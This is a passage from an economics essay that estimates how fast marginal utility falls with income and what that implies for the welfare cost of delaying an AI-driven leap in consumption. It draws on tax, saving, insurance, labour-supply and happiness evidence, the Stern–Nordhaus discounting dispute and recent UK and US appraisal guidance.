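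The size of the leap has a similar effect. With γ = 2, a larger leap adds almost nothing to the loss from a year's delay when the loss is measured in today's consumption. Measured as a permanent share of abundant consumption, the loss rises from 8 percent for a tenfold leap to 50 percent for a hundredfold leap and 91 percent for a thousandfold leap, because losing a given share of consumption reduces utility less when consumption is higher.

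Time preference matters too, because the unit spreads one year's loss over all future years. With γ = 2 and a hundredfold leap, the 50 percent figure falls to 9 percent if ρ is 0.1 percent a year and rises to 75 percent if ρ is 3 percent, while the loss measured in years of today's consumption barely changes.

The problem that Martin and Pindyck describe arises with longer delays. With γ = 2 and time preference back at 1 percent, a ten-year delay does nearly ten times as much harm as a one-year delay, but the permanent cut in abundant consumption, which can never reach 100 percent, rises only from 50 to 90 percent.

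### Matching the unit to the question

Today's consumption is the natural unit for asking what people should sacrifice now to avoid a delay, for example through a tax that funds faster safety research. People would pay out of their present incomes, so the sacrifice should be measured at present marginal utility.

Abundant consumption is a suitable unit for comparing a delay to AI with permanent limits on it. Suppose a government could either allow AI now, with restrictions that permanently reduce its benefits, or wait a year and allow it in full. With γ = 2, the restrictions would have to remove about half of abundant consumption before waiting became better. With γ = 3, restrictions that turned a hundredfold rise in consumption into a tenfold one would be about as bad as the year's delay. These figures are useful for that choice, but they do not show that a year's delay is a catastrophe.

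Economists also use permanent consumption-equivalents to measure the effects of AI. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) add AI to DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. Under weak climate policy, and after allowing for AI's help in adapting to a warmer world, they estimate a permanent climate-related loss of 1.59 percent of consumption if AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and 23.24 percent if it resembles a new industrial revolution. Without the help in adapting, the losses are 2.73 and 25.73 percent. They measure all these losses against consumption in the standard version of DICE with the best climate policy and no AI boom. The same harm would be a different percentage of consumption in the richer world with AI, unless utility were logarithmic.

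A safer way to judge whether a delay is worthwhile is to compare it with another influence on welfare, such as years of life. The comparison divides the utility lost to the delay by the utility of a year of life, without converting the loss into consumption. If a year of life is worth six years of today's consumption, as Jones values it, delaying a hundredfold rise in consumption by one year is as bad for each person as losing 280 days of life with log utility, 60 days with γ = 2 and 30 days with γ = 3.

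Those are days of life at today's standard of living. Days lived in abundance are better, so fewer are needed to match the loss (159, 52 and 28). The choice of standard still matters, especially with log utility, but the welfare cost of delay now falls as curvature rises under either standard.

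## Estimating how fast marginal utility falls

The welfare loss from delaying a hundredfold leap, measured in today's consumption, is nearly five times as large with log utility as with γ = 2, so good evidence about γ matters a great deal. Nobody can observe marginal utility directly. Economists infer it from taxes, saving, shopping, insurance, working hours and surveys, and each inference relies on assumptions that cannot be fully checked against the data.

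### Reading γ off the tax schedule

If a country taxes income so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility, its tax rates reveal γ. With log utility, everyone would pay the same percentage of income. If γ is above 1, a given percentage costs the rich less utility than it costs the poor, so the percentage has to rise with income. Assuming CRRA utility, the formula is

γ = ln(1 − m) / ln(1 − a)

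where a is the average tax rate (the share of a person's whole income that goes in tax) and m is the marginal rate (the share of the last pound).

Suppose a worker pays 20 percent of her income in tax and 30 percent of the last pound she earns. She lives on 80 percent of her income, so an extra after-tax pound is worth 0.8^(−γ) times what it would be worth if she paid no tax. She keeps 70p of the next pound she earns. Her sacrifice stays the same only if that 70p is worth as much to her as a whole pound would be without tax, so 0.7 = 0.8^γ and γ = 1.6. A marginal rate of 20 percent would give γ = 1, and a rate of 36 percent would give γ = 2.

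Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, applied the formula to British earnings between 2000 and 2010, from just above the tax-free allowance to £1.94 million a year. They estimated an elasticity of 1.52 when they weighted each earnings band by its number of taxpayers, and 1.27 when they weighted all bands equally. A series that covers only the average wage but goes back to 1948 gave 1.57, with a much wider margin of error.

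No government sets taxes purely to equalise sacrifice. Ministers also need revenue, worry about discouraging work and respond to lobbying. Voters may also want to help the worst-off for reasons other than diminishing marginal utility. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, surveyed 2,068 people in the UK and found that most care about how equally well-being itself is spread, as well as the total. If tax rates reflect that concern, they are steeper than diminishing marginal utility alone would justify, and the formula overstates γ.

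### Saving, shopping and insurance

People whose marginal utility falls quickly dislike uneven spending, so they postpone less of it when interest rates rise. Rearranging the Ramsey rule gives an Euler equation, in which consumption grows at a rate of (r − ρ)/γ, where r is the real interest rate. In British data for 1975 to 2011, Groom and Maddison found that consumption grew 0.63 percentage points faster when the interest rate was one point higher. That makes γ about 1/0.63, or 1.58, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.99.

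The equation assumes that people can borrow and save as much as they like at the going rate. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an evidence review for the UK Treasury, shows that other data give very different answers. One study of British mortgage borrowers implies a γ of about 10, while a meta-analysis of 2,735 estimates implies 2.5 to 3.3 for people who own financial assets. The estimates vary so much partly because γ is 1 divided by the response to interest rates, so a response of 0.5 gives a γ of 2 and a response of 0.1 gives a γ of 10.

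The economist Ragnar Frisch devised a method that estimates γ from how people's purchases of a good such as food respond to income and price. It assumes that the utility people get from food does not depend on what else they have (additive preferences). People who get richer then buy more food only because each pound matters less to them, and a cut in the price of food works the same way. In British spending data for 1964 to 2010, a 1 percent rise in income raised food purchases by 0.39 percent, about as much as a 3.5 percent price cut would. The value of a pound must then have fallen by about 3.5 percent, so γ is about 3.5. Groom and Maddison's full estimate is 3.57, but the margin of error runs from below zero to nearly 8. They also repeat a warning that the method tends to give values between 1 and 3 even when preferences are not additive, so a plausible result is weak evidence that the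 estimate is right.

People buy insurance even though it costs more than it pays out on average, because an uninsured loss would hurt more than the premium does. In the model that Groom and Maddison use, the share of wealth that people leave uninsured equals the insurer's mark-up divided by γ. For example, if premiums are 50 percent above claims and people leave a quarter of their wealth uninsured, γ is 2. The British data give an estimate of 2.19.

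Other choices about risk are hard to fit with any single γ. Freeman and Groom cite laboratory gambles for real money that imply 0.3 to 0.5, and choices of car-insurance deductible that sometimes imply more than 10. Much of insurance buyers' apparent caution seems to come from misjudging or overweighting small probabilities rather than from the curvature of utility. The most extreme figure comes from the stock market, where explaining the high returns on shares takes a γ of around 30 or more unless one assumes something like Barro's rare disasters.

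### Hours of work

Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, looks at how people respond to higher wages. A 1 percent rise in the wage increases the pay for an extra hour of work by 1 percent, but it also makes the worker richer, which lowers the value of each dollar by γ percent. Someone who lives entirely on wages will therefore work longer hours if γ is below 1 and shorter hours if it is above 1. With a γ of 3 or 4, people would cut their hours sharply whenever their pay went up, which labour economists do not find.

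For people with other income, Chetty compares how much less they work when they receive unearned money with how much more they work when their hourly pay rises but their standard of living stays the same. A larger first response relative to the second implies a higher γ. Across 33 sets of estimates, γ averages 0.71 and ranges from 0.15 to 1.78.

These figures are based on the assumption that people enjoy consumption equally whether or not they work. If working makes spending more valuable, people might keep working as wages rise even though γ is high. Chetty bounds this effect using evidence that consumption falls by no more than about 10 percent when people lose their jobs. Allowing for a fall of that size raises the average γ only to 0.97. For γ to exceed 2, wage rises would have to reduce working hours by more than any of the 33 sets of estimates indicates.

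This evidence counts against assuming a γ of 2 or 3. It also concerns lasting changes in pay, which resemble an era of abundance more than a one-off loss like a dented car does. But many employees can't choose their hours freely, and custom and labour law may affect hours as much as the value of money does.

### Asking people

Surveys of life satisfaction offer a way to estimate γ without inferring utility from behaviour. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) used six surveys with about 212,000 responses from more than 50 countries. After controlling for age, education, marriage and employment, it estimated the γ that best fits the CRRA formula to the relationship between household income and reported happiness. The six estimates lie between 1.19 and 1.34, and the combined estimate is 1.26.

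The method assumes that answers measure utility in a way that is comparable between people, and that each step on the scale is equally large. If moving from 8 to 9 takes a bigger improvement in someone's life than moving from 4 to 5, the estimate of γ is too high. Layard and colleagues found some evidence of this, but correcting for it lowered the combined figure only to 1.24.

Researchers can also ask people to make hypothetical choices, such as whether to accept a gamble with an even chance of doubling their income for life or cutting it by some fraction. Someone with γ = 1 would accept any cut smaller than half. With γ = 2 the limit is a third, and with γ = 4 it is 19 percent. In a large survey of older Americans that Freeman and Groom include, answers about gambles over lifetime income imply a γ of around 4. The same people's answers about how they would like to spread income over their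 lives imply about 5, but those who were cautious about gambles were no more likely than others to want smooth incomes. If a single utility function governed both kinds of choice, the answers should have been correlated.

An online survey by Atkinson and colleagues, which Groom and Maddison cite, found even larger gaps. The median γ was 3 to 5 for risk, 2 to 3 for inequality between people and 8.8 for inequality over time. Respondents had no money at stake and may have reacted to the wording, so these numbers deserve less weight than the others.

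### Combining the estimates

Groom and Maddison averaged their British results with the life-satisfaction estimate for Britain. They weighted each estimate by 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so more precise estimates count for more.

| Evidence | γ | Standard error | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax, 2000–2010 | 1.52 | 0.05 | 85% |
| Income tax since 1948 | 1.57 | 0.48 | 1% |
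| Saving and interest rates | 1.58 | 0.21 | 4% |
| Food purchases | 3.57 | 2.19 | under 0.1% |
| Insurance | 2.19 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Life satisfaction | 1.32 | 0.17 | 7% |

The average is 1.53, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61, which excludes log utility (a value of 1). But the interval is narrow mainly because of the recent tax data. The standard error of that estimate reflects how closely tax rates fit the formula and doesn't account for the chance that governments never aimed at equal sacrifice. Without that estimate, the average is 1.60 and the interval widens to 1.38 to 1.82, which still excludes 1. Neither average includes Chetty's labour-supply results, which would have lowered both.

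Freeman and Groom also include a much larger synthesis, a 2023 meta-analysis by Acland and Greenberg. It pools 1,711 estimates from 158 American and British studies over four decades. The mean is 1.61, with an interval of 1.18 to 2.05. Nearly all the studies are about saving, and only seven use something other than saving or consumer demand. Studies since 2000 average 1.1 and older ones 1.9, but the difference is not statistically significant after controlling for method and country.

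A meta-analysis can mislead if journals turn down results that look weak or implausible. Acland and Greenberg found little sign of this among the saving studies. More than half of the estimates are statistically insignificant, 14 percent are negative (which would mean that marginal utility rises with income) and 26 percent are above 5. It would take about 100 missing studies, all with a γ near 4 or all near −1, to move the mean to the edge of its interval. However, the method so often gives impossible answers that any single saving study is weak evidence about γ. Researchers or journals may have filtered the estimates from other methods, since none of those is negative or above 5.

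Freeman and Groom give most weight to social choices such as taxation, to life satisfaction and to expert judgement, and use saving and insurance mainly as cross-checks. In the inequality studies they survey, tax and income-distribution choices within countries mostly imply a γ between 1 and 2, but the amounts rich countries give in foreign aid imply about 0.4 to 0.7. Groom and Maddison had argued that γ is roughly the same for risk, time and inequality. The 2026 review calls that equality "an imposed structure rather than an empirical fact", and its recommended value, 1.25, is partly an ethical choice.

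A range of 1 to 2 seems fair for present-day incomes, with 1.5 as a central value. If the CRRA formula holds over the whole of a hundredfold leap, the welfare cost of delaying that leap by a year is 1.5 to 2.0 years of today's consumption using Groom and Maddison's interval, and 0.9 to 3.1 years using Acland and Greenberg's.

### What choices cannot reveal

Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that data on choices cannot settle the value of γ. Choices show which option people prefer, but not how much better off it makes them.

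A woman with $40,000 a year might be indifferent between keeping that income and taking an even chance of $80,000 or $26,700. The usual method would give her a γ of 2. But her well-being v could really be the logarithm of her consumption c, and she could also dislike gambling with her well-being, choosing, for instance, whatever gives the highest average of −e^(−v). Since v = ln c, that expression equals −1/c, which is the CRRA formula for γ = 2 apart from a constant. She would then make the same choice in every gamble as someone whose well-being really has a γ of 2. Yet delaying a hundredfold rise in consumption by a year would cost her 4.61 years of consumption, instead of the 0.99 years implied by a γ of 2.

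Hammitt calls the inference from risk to marginal utility "logically flawed", and he objects in a similar way to inferring it from saving. People may want steady consumption for its own sake, not only because extra money matters less in good years. The philosopher John Broome and the legal scholar Matthew Adler avoid the problem by assuming that people are neutral about risks to their own well-being. The woman's caution can then come only from diminishing marginal utility. But Hammitt points out that her choices cannot confirm this extra assumption.

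He concludes that analysts have to choose their weights by judgement, which evidence such as life satisfaction can inform. The estimates give his objection some support. If people are cautious partly because they dislike risk itself, estimates of γ based on insurance should be higher than those based on life satisfaction. In the British data they are, at 2.19 against 1.32. This is a reason to take values close to 1 seriously, even though the pooled averages are higher.

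### Incomes far above the data

Even a perfect estimate for today's incomes would not cover most of the rise from $40,000 to $4 million a year. The British tax data include a few people with incomes in the millions, but they hardly affect the result because it is weighted by the number of taxpayers. The happiness study left out the 5 percent of people with the highest incomes for their circumstances and the 5 percent with the lowest, partly because income and happiness showed no clear relationship among them.

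In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), Acland assesses American regulations by giving a dollar more weight if it goes to a poorer person. He keeps the weight between one fifth and 5 times its value at a reference income. These limits apply below about $14,000 and above about $140,000 a year, after tax and adjusted for household size, and about 85 percent of US households fall between the two thresholds. Acland writes that academics "know little about the marginal utility of income outside this range", though he calls the exact thresholds arbitrary. One purpose of the limits is to stop effects on the very poor from outweighing everything else. Between the thresholds, a tenfold rise in income cuts the weight 25-fold, which corresponds to a γ of 1.4.

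To see how much the missing evidence matters, suppose that γ is 1.5 at every income up to $140,000 and unknown above that. The table shows how much the $40,000 household would lose from a year's delay, measured in years of its present consumption. The five rows differ only in how utility behaves above $140,000.

| γ above $140,000 | Tenfold leap | Hundredfold leap | Thousandfold leap |
|---|---|---|---|
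| Extra consumption adds nothing | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1.5 | 1.37 | 1.80 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 1.49 | 2.72 | 3.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 5.58 | 17.9 |

The loss is at least 0.93 years in every row, because the rise from $40,000 to $140,000 is worth that much by itself. The loss has no corresponding upper limit. The rows differ by less than a factor of two for a tenfold leap but by almost a factor of twenty for a thousandfold leap. A γ above 1 in today's data does not show that utility has a ceiling, because γ could fall to 1 or below at incomes that few people have reached.

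Extending Acland's upper cap to abundance would be a mistake. The cap holds the value of a dollar constant above $140,000, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0 there. With γ at 1.5 below the cap, the delay of a hundredfold leap would then be equivalent to losing almost 16 years of consumption. The cap matters little in a study of a workplace-safety rule, where few of the dollars go to people far above it, but most of the dollars in a hundredfold leap lie above the cap.

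γ can depend on the size of a change in income as well as on the level of income. *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion* examines people who have commitments, such as a house, that are costly to change. A moderate loss of income hurts them a great deal because they must cut food and other flexible spending to absorb it. After a large change, they would move house and adjust all their spending. The paper finds that γ is about ten times as high for moderate shocks as for large ones. A hundredfold rise in income is a very large change, so estimates from insurance and other modest risks probably understate the welfare lost by delaying it. Chetty's estimates from working hours, which average at most 0.97, are a better guide to large changes, although they too come from people with ordinary incomes.

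## Describing behaviour or making an ethical judgement

Estimates of γ disagree partly because the CRRA formula uses this one number to represent three things: how much people dislike risk, how much they dislike having more in some years than in others, and how much more a dollar matters to a poor person than to a rich one. These attitudes need not go together. A woman might insure everything she owns, live happily on very little as a student because she expects a good salary later, and vote against every tax on the rich.

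In a 2009 online survey, Atkinson and colleagues asked more than 3,000 people about all three. The median answers were far apart, and each person's answers were only weakly correlated, so how cautious someone was about gambles was a poor guide to how much inequality they would accept.

### Separating risk from time

In 1989 the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a utility function that uses one number for risk and another for time. The value V of everything from this year onwards is

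V = [(1 − β) × c^(1−θ) + β × K^(1−θ)]^(1/(1−θ))

Here c is this year's consumption, β is the weight on later years, and K is the certainty equivalent of the uncertain future. The parameter θ measures dislike of uneven consumption over time, and α measures aversion to risk, which is used only to calculate K. When α and θ are equal, people make the same choices as they would with CRRA utility. When there is no risk, α has no effect.

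Suppose AI is equally likely to multiply consumption by 10 or by 1,000, and nobody learns which until it happens. The table shows the loss from a one-year delay, measured in years of today's consumption.

| Aversion to risk (α) | Dislike of unevenness over time (θ) | Loss from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.61 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 |

Raising risk aversion from 1 to 3 lowers the loss by less than half, while raising θ by the same amount lowers it by nearly 90 percent. θ matters most because delay mainly moves consumption between years.

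Confusing risk aversion with θ can produce very large errors. Barro's model of rare disasters combines a risk aversion of 4 with a θ of only 0.5. Someone who put the 4 into the delay formula would estimate that delaying a guaranteed hundredfold rise in consumption by a year loses the equivalent of a third of a year's consumption. The preferences in Barro's model imply a loss of 18 years' consumption. For the same reason, the very high values of γ that economists infer from share prices and insurance are weak evidence about the welfare lost by waiting.

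The third role of γ, expressing how much a planner cares about inequality between people, becomes important if abundance is many decades away. The people who would have enjoyed the extra year of abundance are then different from those who could make sacrifices today to bring it forward. If abundance is only a few years away, they are mostly the same people.

### Deriving the Ramsey rule

The Ramsey rule, r = ρ + γg, comes from a simple trade. A society gives up a dollar of consumption this year and gets 1 + r dollars next year. The sacrifice costs u′(c₀) in utility, where c₀ is this year's consumption. The return adds (1 + r) × u′(c₁), where c₁ is next year's consumption, and pure time preference reduces the weight on that gain to 1/(1 + ρ). The trade is neither good nor bad when the cost equals the gain. With CRRA utility, growth at rate g divides marginal utility by (1 + g)^γ, so

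1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ

For small rates this is very close to r = ρ + γg, and with continuous compounding the short formula is exact. (Many authors write δ for ρ.) With ρ at 0.5 percent, the results are:

| Growth | γ | Discount rate | Value today of $100 in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 2.5% | $78 |
| 2% | 2 | 4.5% | $64 |
| 10% | 1 | 10.5% | $35 |
| 10% | 2 | 20.5% | $13 |

People who disagree about γ can still roughly agree on what a dollar in ten years is worth if growth is 2 percent. But at 10 percent growth, that dollar is worth almost three times as much with γ = 1 as with γ = 2.

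The rule values small changes to an otherwise fixed consumption path. Freeman and Groom write the exact effect of a project as a difference between two utilities and treat the discount rate as an approximation to it. The approximation is very inaccurate for a hundredfold increase in consumption. With γ = 2, the true loss from a year's delay is 0.99 years of consumption, but the approximation gives 99 if it uses today's marginal utility and 0.01 if it uses that of people who are already rich.

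### Stern against Nordhaus

Economists can use the Ramsey rule to find values of ρ and γ that fit observed interest rates and growth, or they can choose ρ and γ on ethical grounds and calculate the discount rate that follows. The best-known dispute over which approach to use concerned climate change.

In his 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern treated discounting as an ethical judgement. He set ρ at 0.1 percent, solely to allow for the chance that humanity does not survive, and γ at 1. With growth of about 1.3 percent, this gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus, the economist who developed the DICE climate model, replied in 2007 with a ρ of 1.5 percent and a γ of 2, chosen to match the returns people earn on investments. With 2 percent growth, his rate is 5.5 percent. Climate damage of $100 a century from now is worth about $25 today at Stern's rate and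 41 cents at Nordhaus's.

Stern's best argument is that market rates reflect how living people trade off their own consumption, and the unborn cannot take part. It is hard to see why people's welfare should count for less because they are born later. Market rates also depend on taxes and the existing distribution of wealth, neither of which is an ethical basis for deciding what one generation owes another.

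Nordhaus's best argument is that other investments could leave descendants more than a climate project would. If ordinary investments return 5.5 percent, a dollar invested today becomes about $245 in a century. A climate project that returns 1.4 percent turns it into $4. Even someone who cares about future and living people equally should prefer to leave descendants the $245. The argument holds only if governments would make the other investment and every later generation would leave the money invested, which nobody can promise.

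Nordhaus also imagined a flaw in the climate system that would destroy 0.1 percent of consumption every year, starting in 2200. With Stern's parameter values, it would be worth giving up 56 percent of one year's world consumption today to prevent it. That seems absurd, and the figure is so high mainly because of Stern's γ. If γ were 2 and growth 1.3 percent, the justified sacrifice would be about half a percent, even with Stern's very low time preference.

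The case for a higher γ can also be ethical. The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that if capital always earned 4 percent, Stern's values of ρ and γ would require people to save 97.5 percent of their income for their much richer descendants. Raising γ to 3 would reduce this to about a third. Dasgupta agreed that ρ should be close to zero but thought that setting γ to 1 would require far too much sacrifice from earlier, poorer generations.

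Market returns alone cannot determine γ. With growth at 2 percent, a return of 5.5 percent is consistent with Nordhaus's values, but also with a ρ of 0.1 percent and a γ of 2.7. Under the second pair, the loss from delaying a hundredfold leap by one year would be 0.59 years of consumption instead of 0.99.

Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje (2018) surveyed about 200 experts, who disagreed less about the discount rate than about how to reach it. The median answers were 0.5 percent for ρ, 1 for γ and 2 percent for the discount rate, and more than three-quarters of the experts found 2 percent acceptable. But most recommended a rate different from the one their own answers implied under the Ramsey rule. On average, they wanted governments to give ethical considerations somewhat more weight than market evidence. Agreement on 2 percent is little help in evaluating a delay, because γ matters there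 by itself.

### The British review of 2026

The Green Book is the British Treasury's manual for judging public projects. Until October 2026 it set ρ at 0.5 percent, γ at 1 and growth at 2 percent, and added 1 percent for catastrophic risk, for a discount rate of 3.5 percent. The independent review that Freeman and Groom completed on 30 June 2026 recommends a γ of 1.25 and growth of 1.5 percent. The old growth figure was an average for 1949 to 1999, and is no longer supported by official forecasts or by growth over the past 50 years.

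These two changes nearly cancel, since 1.25 × 1.5 is 1.875 and 1 × 2 is 2. A new deduction of 0.5 percentage points for the possibility of severe economic disasters lowers the rule's rate to 1.875 percent. Freeman and Groom round this to 2 percent after comparing it with the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, a survey and other governments' practice. They then add 1 percentage point because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well, which makes the final rate 3 percent.

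They put the most likely range for γ at 1 to 1.5. The Green Book already used a separate value of 1.3 to give extra weight to projects that help poorer people, and the review changes both values to 1.25 for simplicity. A pound for someone with half the average income then counts 2.4 times as much as a pound for someone with the average income.

In the technical annexes, Freeman and Groom prefer evidence from social choices to evidence from private ones because someone may rightly favour their own family when saving for retirement but be more impartial when thinking as a citizen. Critics of utilitarian planning have long worried about a "Government House" morality, in which officials impose values that the public does not share. Freeman and Groom's answer, taken from Dasgupta, is to publish the reasons for each value and test it against its consequences. Respondents to their survey disagreed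 about the values. Two-thirds of the 89 wanted the existing ones changed, yet the median recommendations for ρ and γ were the existing ones. The median γ among the nine experts who answered was 1.4.

Some respondents wanted to keep the ethical approach. For example, CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* recommends keeping a discount rate based on social preferences instead of switching to one based on market returns.

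The government adopted the 3 percent rate, which the Treasury announced on 4 September, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in the October Budget. University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised a new review every five years. The 3 percent rate does not by itself commit the Treasury to a γ of 1.25, because a γ of 1 with slightly faster growth would produce the same rate.

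In the review, Freeman and Groom also consider a standard discount rate unsuitable for "transformational" projects, which may change the growth rate of the economy itself, and recommend calculating the effect on welfare directly. This suggests that the 3 percent rate should not be applied to the arrival of advanced AI. They also propose a lower rate, 1.5 percent, for projects such as pandemic preparedness that pay off in disasters, when people are poor and each pound matters most. Abundance is the opposite case, since its benefits come when people are already rich.

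### The American guidance

In November 2023 the US government revised Circular A-4, its guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. The revision allowed agencies to give more weight to poorer people's gains and losses, using a γ of 1.4. At that value, a dollar for someone with half the reference income counts for about 2.6 times as much as a dollar for someone at the reference income.

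The guidance is no longer in force. In an executive order, the White House (2025) told the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. The office did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. Two months later, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, the office's director, Vought (2025), replaced the companion guidance for federal programmes with the 1992 version.

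The 2003 circular estimates people's time preference by taking the average yield on ten-year government bonds since 1973, 8.1 percent, and subtracting average inflation of 5 percent, which gives a real rate of about 3 percent. Freeman and Groom find this hard to defend even as a description of behaviour, because a bond yield from 1996 reflects what traders expected at the time for the next ten years. The withdrawal of the 1.4 figure was a policy change and is not evidence that the estimate was wrong.

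### Using the same γ for equality and for delay

The disputed values directly affect how much is lost through delay. The last column of the table gives the loss, in years of today's consumption, from delaying a hundredfold leap by one year.

| Values | ρ | γ | Growth | ρ + γg | Loss from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 4.61 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.99 |
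| Expert survey, medians | 0.5% | 1 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 4.61 |
| Green Book before October 2026 | 0.5% | 1 | 2% | 2.5% | 4.61 |
| Proposed for the UK in 2026 | 0.5% | 1.25 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.74 |

The modest British change from 1 to 1.25 would cut the estimated loss by 40 percent, although it hardly affects the Ramsey rate.

A low γ favours action on climate change, because it gives more weight to the losses of richer descendants. It also makes the loss from postponing abundance look larger. But Stern's low rate of time preference, ρ, favours delay when delay reduces the risk of losing abundance for good. A permanent loss is equivalent to losing 1/ρ years of the annual gain, which is 1,000 years with Stern's ρ and about 67 with Nordhaus's. If consumption would stay at today's level for ever without abundance, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of never reaching abundance by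 at least 0.1 percentage points on Stern's values, or 1.5 points on Nordhaus's. Someone who adopts Stern's ethics should therefore regard each year of delay as a greater loss than someone who adopts Nordhaus's, but should accept it for a much smaller reduction in risk.

To be consistent, an egalitarian must also use the same γ for inequality and for delay. Suppose a planner sets γ at 2 because inequality is bad, so that a dollar counts four times as much for someone with half the income. The same formula makes a dollar count for one ten-thousandth as much once everyone is a hundred times richer. The planner cannot then argue that waiting is terrible by switching to log utility, which would make the loss from delay nearly five times as large. Likewise, someone who uses a γ of 2 to play down the loss from delay should accept heavy weights for the poor in tax and spending decisions.

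There is one legitimate way to use two numbers. A planner might believe that each person's well-being follows the logarithm of consumption, and also that the well-being of people with worse lives deserves extra weight. Together, these beliefs could give a γ of 2 for comparisons between people. But if the same person would both make the sacrifice for faster progress and enjoy it, the extra weight applies equally to what that person gives up and gains, so it cancels. The loss from delay is then 4.61 years. The planner has to state which part of the 2 describes well-being and which part expresses a concern for equality, and keep to that division throughout.

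### Whether private caution can guide a public choice

People reveal their aversion to risk when they buy insurance or choose a job. But a government that speeds up or slows down AI chooses for everyone, including those who would have chosen differently. It is an open question whether it can base that decision on the risk aversion people show in their own choices.

One argument for basing policy on the public's own attitude to risk is that the public bears the consequences, and people are usually the best judges of what is good for them. A regulator who is much more cautious than the public denies people gains they would have accepted some risk to get, and one who is much bolder exposes them to dangers they would have refused. The economist John Harsanyi offered a deeper reason, which is that someone who did not know which member of society they would turn out to be would see every distribution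 of income as a gamble, and so would judge inequality with the same γ that they apply to risk.

The other answer is that consent matters. A miner who accepts a dangerous job gets extra pay and can leave, but nobody can opt out of a risk that AI imposes on the whole world. Children and people not yet born make no choices that would show how cautious they are. Private choices also don't show whether people should suffer losses together. Suppose each person has a 10 percent chance of losing half their consumption. If the risks are independent, about a tenth of the population loses and the rest can help them. If a single event determines the outcome for everyone, there is a 10 percent chance that nobody is left unharmed to help. Each person's own gamble is the same in both cases, so a calculation based on private risk aversion counts them as equally bad. Someone who cares mainly about inequality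 might even prefer the shared risk, because either everyone loses or nobody does.

The descriptive answer is convincing for the consumption that people lose by waiting. Those who wait are largely the people whose saving, work and life satisfaction the data describe, and they lose something they already trade in daily life. The ethical answer is stronger for the danger that the delay is meant to reduce. Insurance policies and wages can show what a small personal risk is worth to the person who takes it, but how much shared risk a society should run is a public decision. Freeman and Groom quote Dasgupta's remark that "social ethics contains an irremediably democratic element."

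## Does consumption stop mattering at some point?

Under CRRA, an extra dollar always adds some utility, whatever the value of γ. But if people reach a level of consumption beyond which more adds nothing, the delay formula overstates what they lose by waiting.

The economist John Maynard Keynes expected people in rich countries to be close to that point by about now. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he divided needs into absolute ones, such as a warm house, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, such as the biggest house in the street, which they satisfy only by getting ahead of others. Keynes thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. But he predicted that within a hundred years the standard of living in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high, and that people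 might by then have met their absolute needs and turned to other things. He thought three hours of work a day would then be plenty, and that people would work mainly because they like to have something to do.

Keynes was about right on income. Growth of 2 percent a year, the long-run American average, multiplies living standards by 6.7 between 1930 and 2026. He was wrong about work, since most employees still work far more than 15 hours a week. They may be competing for rank, as his idea of relative needs would suggest, or buying things that nobody could buy in 1930. Absolute needs may also extend further up the income scale than he thought.

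### Looking for a plateau

In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 answers to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). They also said whether they had felt happy, worried or sad the day before. Ladder scores rose steadily with the logarithm of income, even in the top group, which earned over $120,000. Feelings improved with income only up to about $75,000. That figure became famous, often without the qualification that it applied only to feelings.

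Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, found no plateau in life evaluation as income rises. Across 155 countries, the ladder score was 0.17 standard deviations higher for each doubling of income per person in countries below $15,000 a head, and 0.47 higher in those above. Among households, the link between income and life evaluation was stronger above $15,000 than below it in 61 of the 98 countries compared. An American poll with unusually high income categories showed no flattening either, but only 23 of its 1,014 respondents had incomes above $250,000.

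In *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world* (2018), Andrew Jebb and three other psychologists fitted flexible curves to answers from 1.7 million people in the Gallup World Poll and found that life evaluation stopped rising at a household income of $95,000. According to Gallup, the thresholds were $60,000 for positive emotions and $75,000 for negative ones. Jebb told Medical Xpress, in *Money only buys happiness* (2018), that well-being declined a little beyond the turning point, perhaps because of the costs of very high incomes.

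*The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) uses the same poll, covering 158 countries from 2009 to 2019, but reaches a different result. A logarithmic curve fits the poorest three quarters of respondents well, but most richer people report *higher* well-being than it predicts. Only 1 percent of the sample had incomes above $75,000 after adjustment for household size, so a turning point near there depends on the very top of the distribution. Errors in reported income matter most there. If the survey wrongly records an ordinary earner as a millionaire, that person's ordinary answer lowers the average for millionaires. When Oparina and colleagues dropped the top and bottom 1 percent of incomes in each country, the link between income and well-being became somewhat stronger.

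### Feelings from moment to moment

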